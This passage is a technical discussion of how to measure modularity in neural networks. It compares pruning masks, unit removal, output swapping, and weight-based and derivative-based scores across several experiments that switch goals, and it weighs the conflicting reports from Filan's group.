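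Training a mask might also create an ability instead of locating one. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early paper from Filan's group, cites evidence that even untrained networks contain subnetworks that classify images well. Training masks on untrained networks would show how often this happens. The inverted mask is less open to this objection because the weights it keeps were not selected to perform any task.

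Removing units is also an unreliable test on the retina task, because the same perfectly modular network would pass under one goal and fail under the other. Suppose the output unit adds L and R, with a bias of −0.5 for OR and −1.5 for AND. If someone removes the unit for L during an OR phase, the network still recognises every right object, so only the left side is damaged. During an AND phase, removing either unit leaves a sum that can never exceed 1, so the network answers no to every picture.

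Swapping outputs between pictures avoids this. An experimenter could run the network on one picture but replace the suspected left group's outputs with those it produced for a second picture. If the group carries only L, the network should answer as if the first picture had the second one's left half. This test works for both goals.

### The disagreement that the 2022 team reported

In its June 2022 list of proposed experiments, the team behind the failed retina replication wrote that modularity scores based on weight sizes and those based on derivatives seemed to give very different answers. One might show statistically significant modularity where the other showed none. The team gave no numbers and didn't say which networks it had scored, so this is only a preliminary observation.

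Weight-based and derivative-based scores can disagree about the same network. A ReLU unit that is off for every picture still has weights, which count fully in a weight-based score. They don't count in a derivative-based score, because small changes to the unit's input have no effect. Weights can also cancel each other, as the team pointed out, so two groups of units can have strong connections between them and exchange very little information.

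The team added a caveat to the evidence that modern networks are somewhat modular. According to Daniel Filan, his group reran its experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than expected by chance. The caveat doesn't specify the measure or the networks.

Filan's papers don't contain such a result. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reported the group's first positive finding, using n-cut with four groups, and now carries a notice that two later papers have superseded it. In the first, Filan and colleagues used n-cut with 12 groups and again found that fully connected networks were more modular than shuffled versions of themselves, unless they were trained with L1 or L2 penalties. In the second, Hod and colleagues used different measures, with mixed results. The closest match is the set of 40 networks that failed with two groups, but only the number of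 groups changed in that case.

Both later papers appeared in 2021, before the team wrote its note, so Filan may have been describing a rerun that his group never published. A rerun that corrected for the scale of the units would fit his description, but this is a guess. The published results are still positive for some kinds of network and negative for others. None of these experiments switched goals, so even a complete reversal of their results would not change the evidence on MVG.

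### Which switching results depend on the measure

The experiments with switching goals used quite different measures, and most used only one.

| Experiment | Measure | Main omissions | Could another measure change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of 2009 | Qm of one weight matrix | None that matter here | Unlikely |
| Gated linear networks | How far each matrix specialised in one task | A test for shared subgoals | Unlikely for whole tasks |
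| Evolved retina repeat of 2022 | Qm | A test for units that carry L or R | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 classes | Q from filter variances | Shuffled weights, correction for scale, removal of groups | Yes |
| Two-digit arithmetic | Change in activations when one digit changes | Known separated and mixed networks for comparison | Yes, in either direction |

Rescaling hidden units cannot affect the 2009 result because the model has none, and its weights are themselves the map from inputs to outputs. In the gated networks, each matrix is a separate path by design, so a modularity score for the wiring would add little.

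The 2022 retina networks might have separated the subgoals without having modular wiring. Clune and colleagues' search for a unit that answers perfectly for one side of the retina would have shown whether they did, if the networks had learned the task.

For CIFAR-10, the rise in Q is small enough to depend on details of the score. The link strengths are variances, so rescaling by 3.2 changes a link as much as rescaling by 10 does in the six-unit example. If the channels were ReLUs, as is usual in such networks, the repeated shrinkage would also have tended to even out the scales of their incoming and outgoing weights. Part of the rise could then be unrelated to how the network divided its work. Shuffling the filters would show how much of the rise came from the distribution of weights alone, but it wouldn't correct for scale, because rescaling also changes the shuffled baseline.

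These runs lack evidence from removing groups. An experimenter could save the network at the end of an airplane phase and again at the end of the next truck phase, then remove the same group from both copies. A group that mattered for only one of the two goals would be a candidate module for that goal, while one that mattered equally for both would more likely carry shared features.

The two-digit result depends most on its measure, since larger biases alone can lower the score. Covariance would remove the effect of biases but wouldn't detect mixing in the last two units, because x + y and x − y are as uncorrelated as x and y. A better choice is the fraction (A − B)/(A + B) from the recurrent-network studies, where A is the variance of a unit's output when only the left digit changes and B is the variance when only the right digit changes. It is 1 for a unit that holds x, −1 for one that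 holds y, and 0 for one that holds x + y or x − y. Rescaling the unit's output or adding a constant to it doesn't change the fraction. Anyone who still had the trained networks could calculate it without retraining them.
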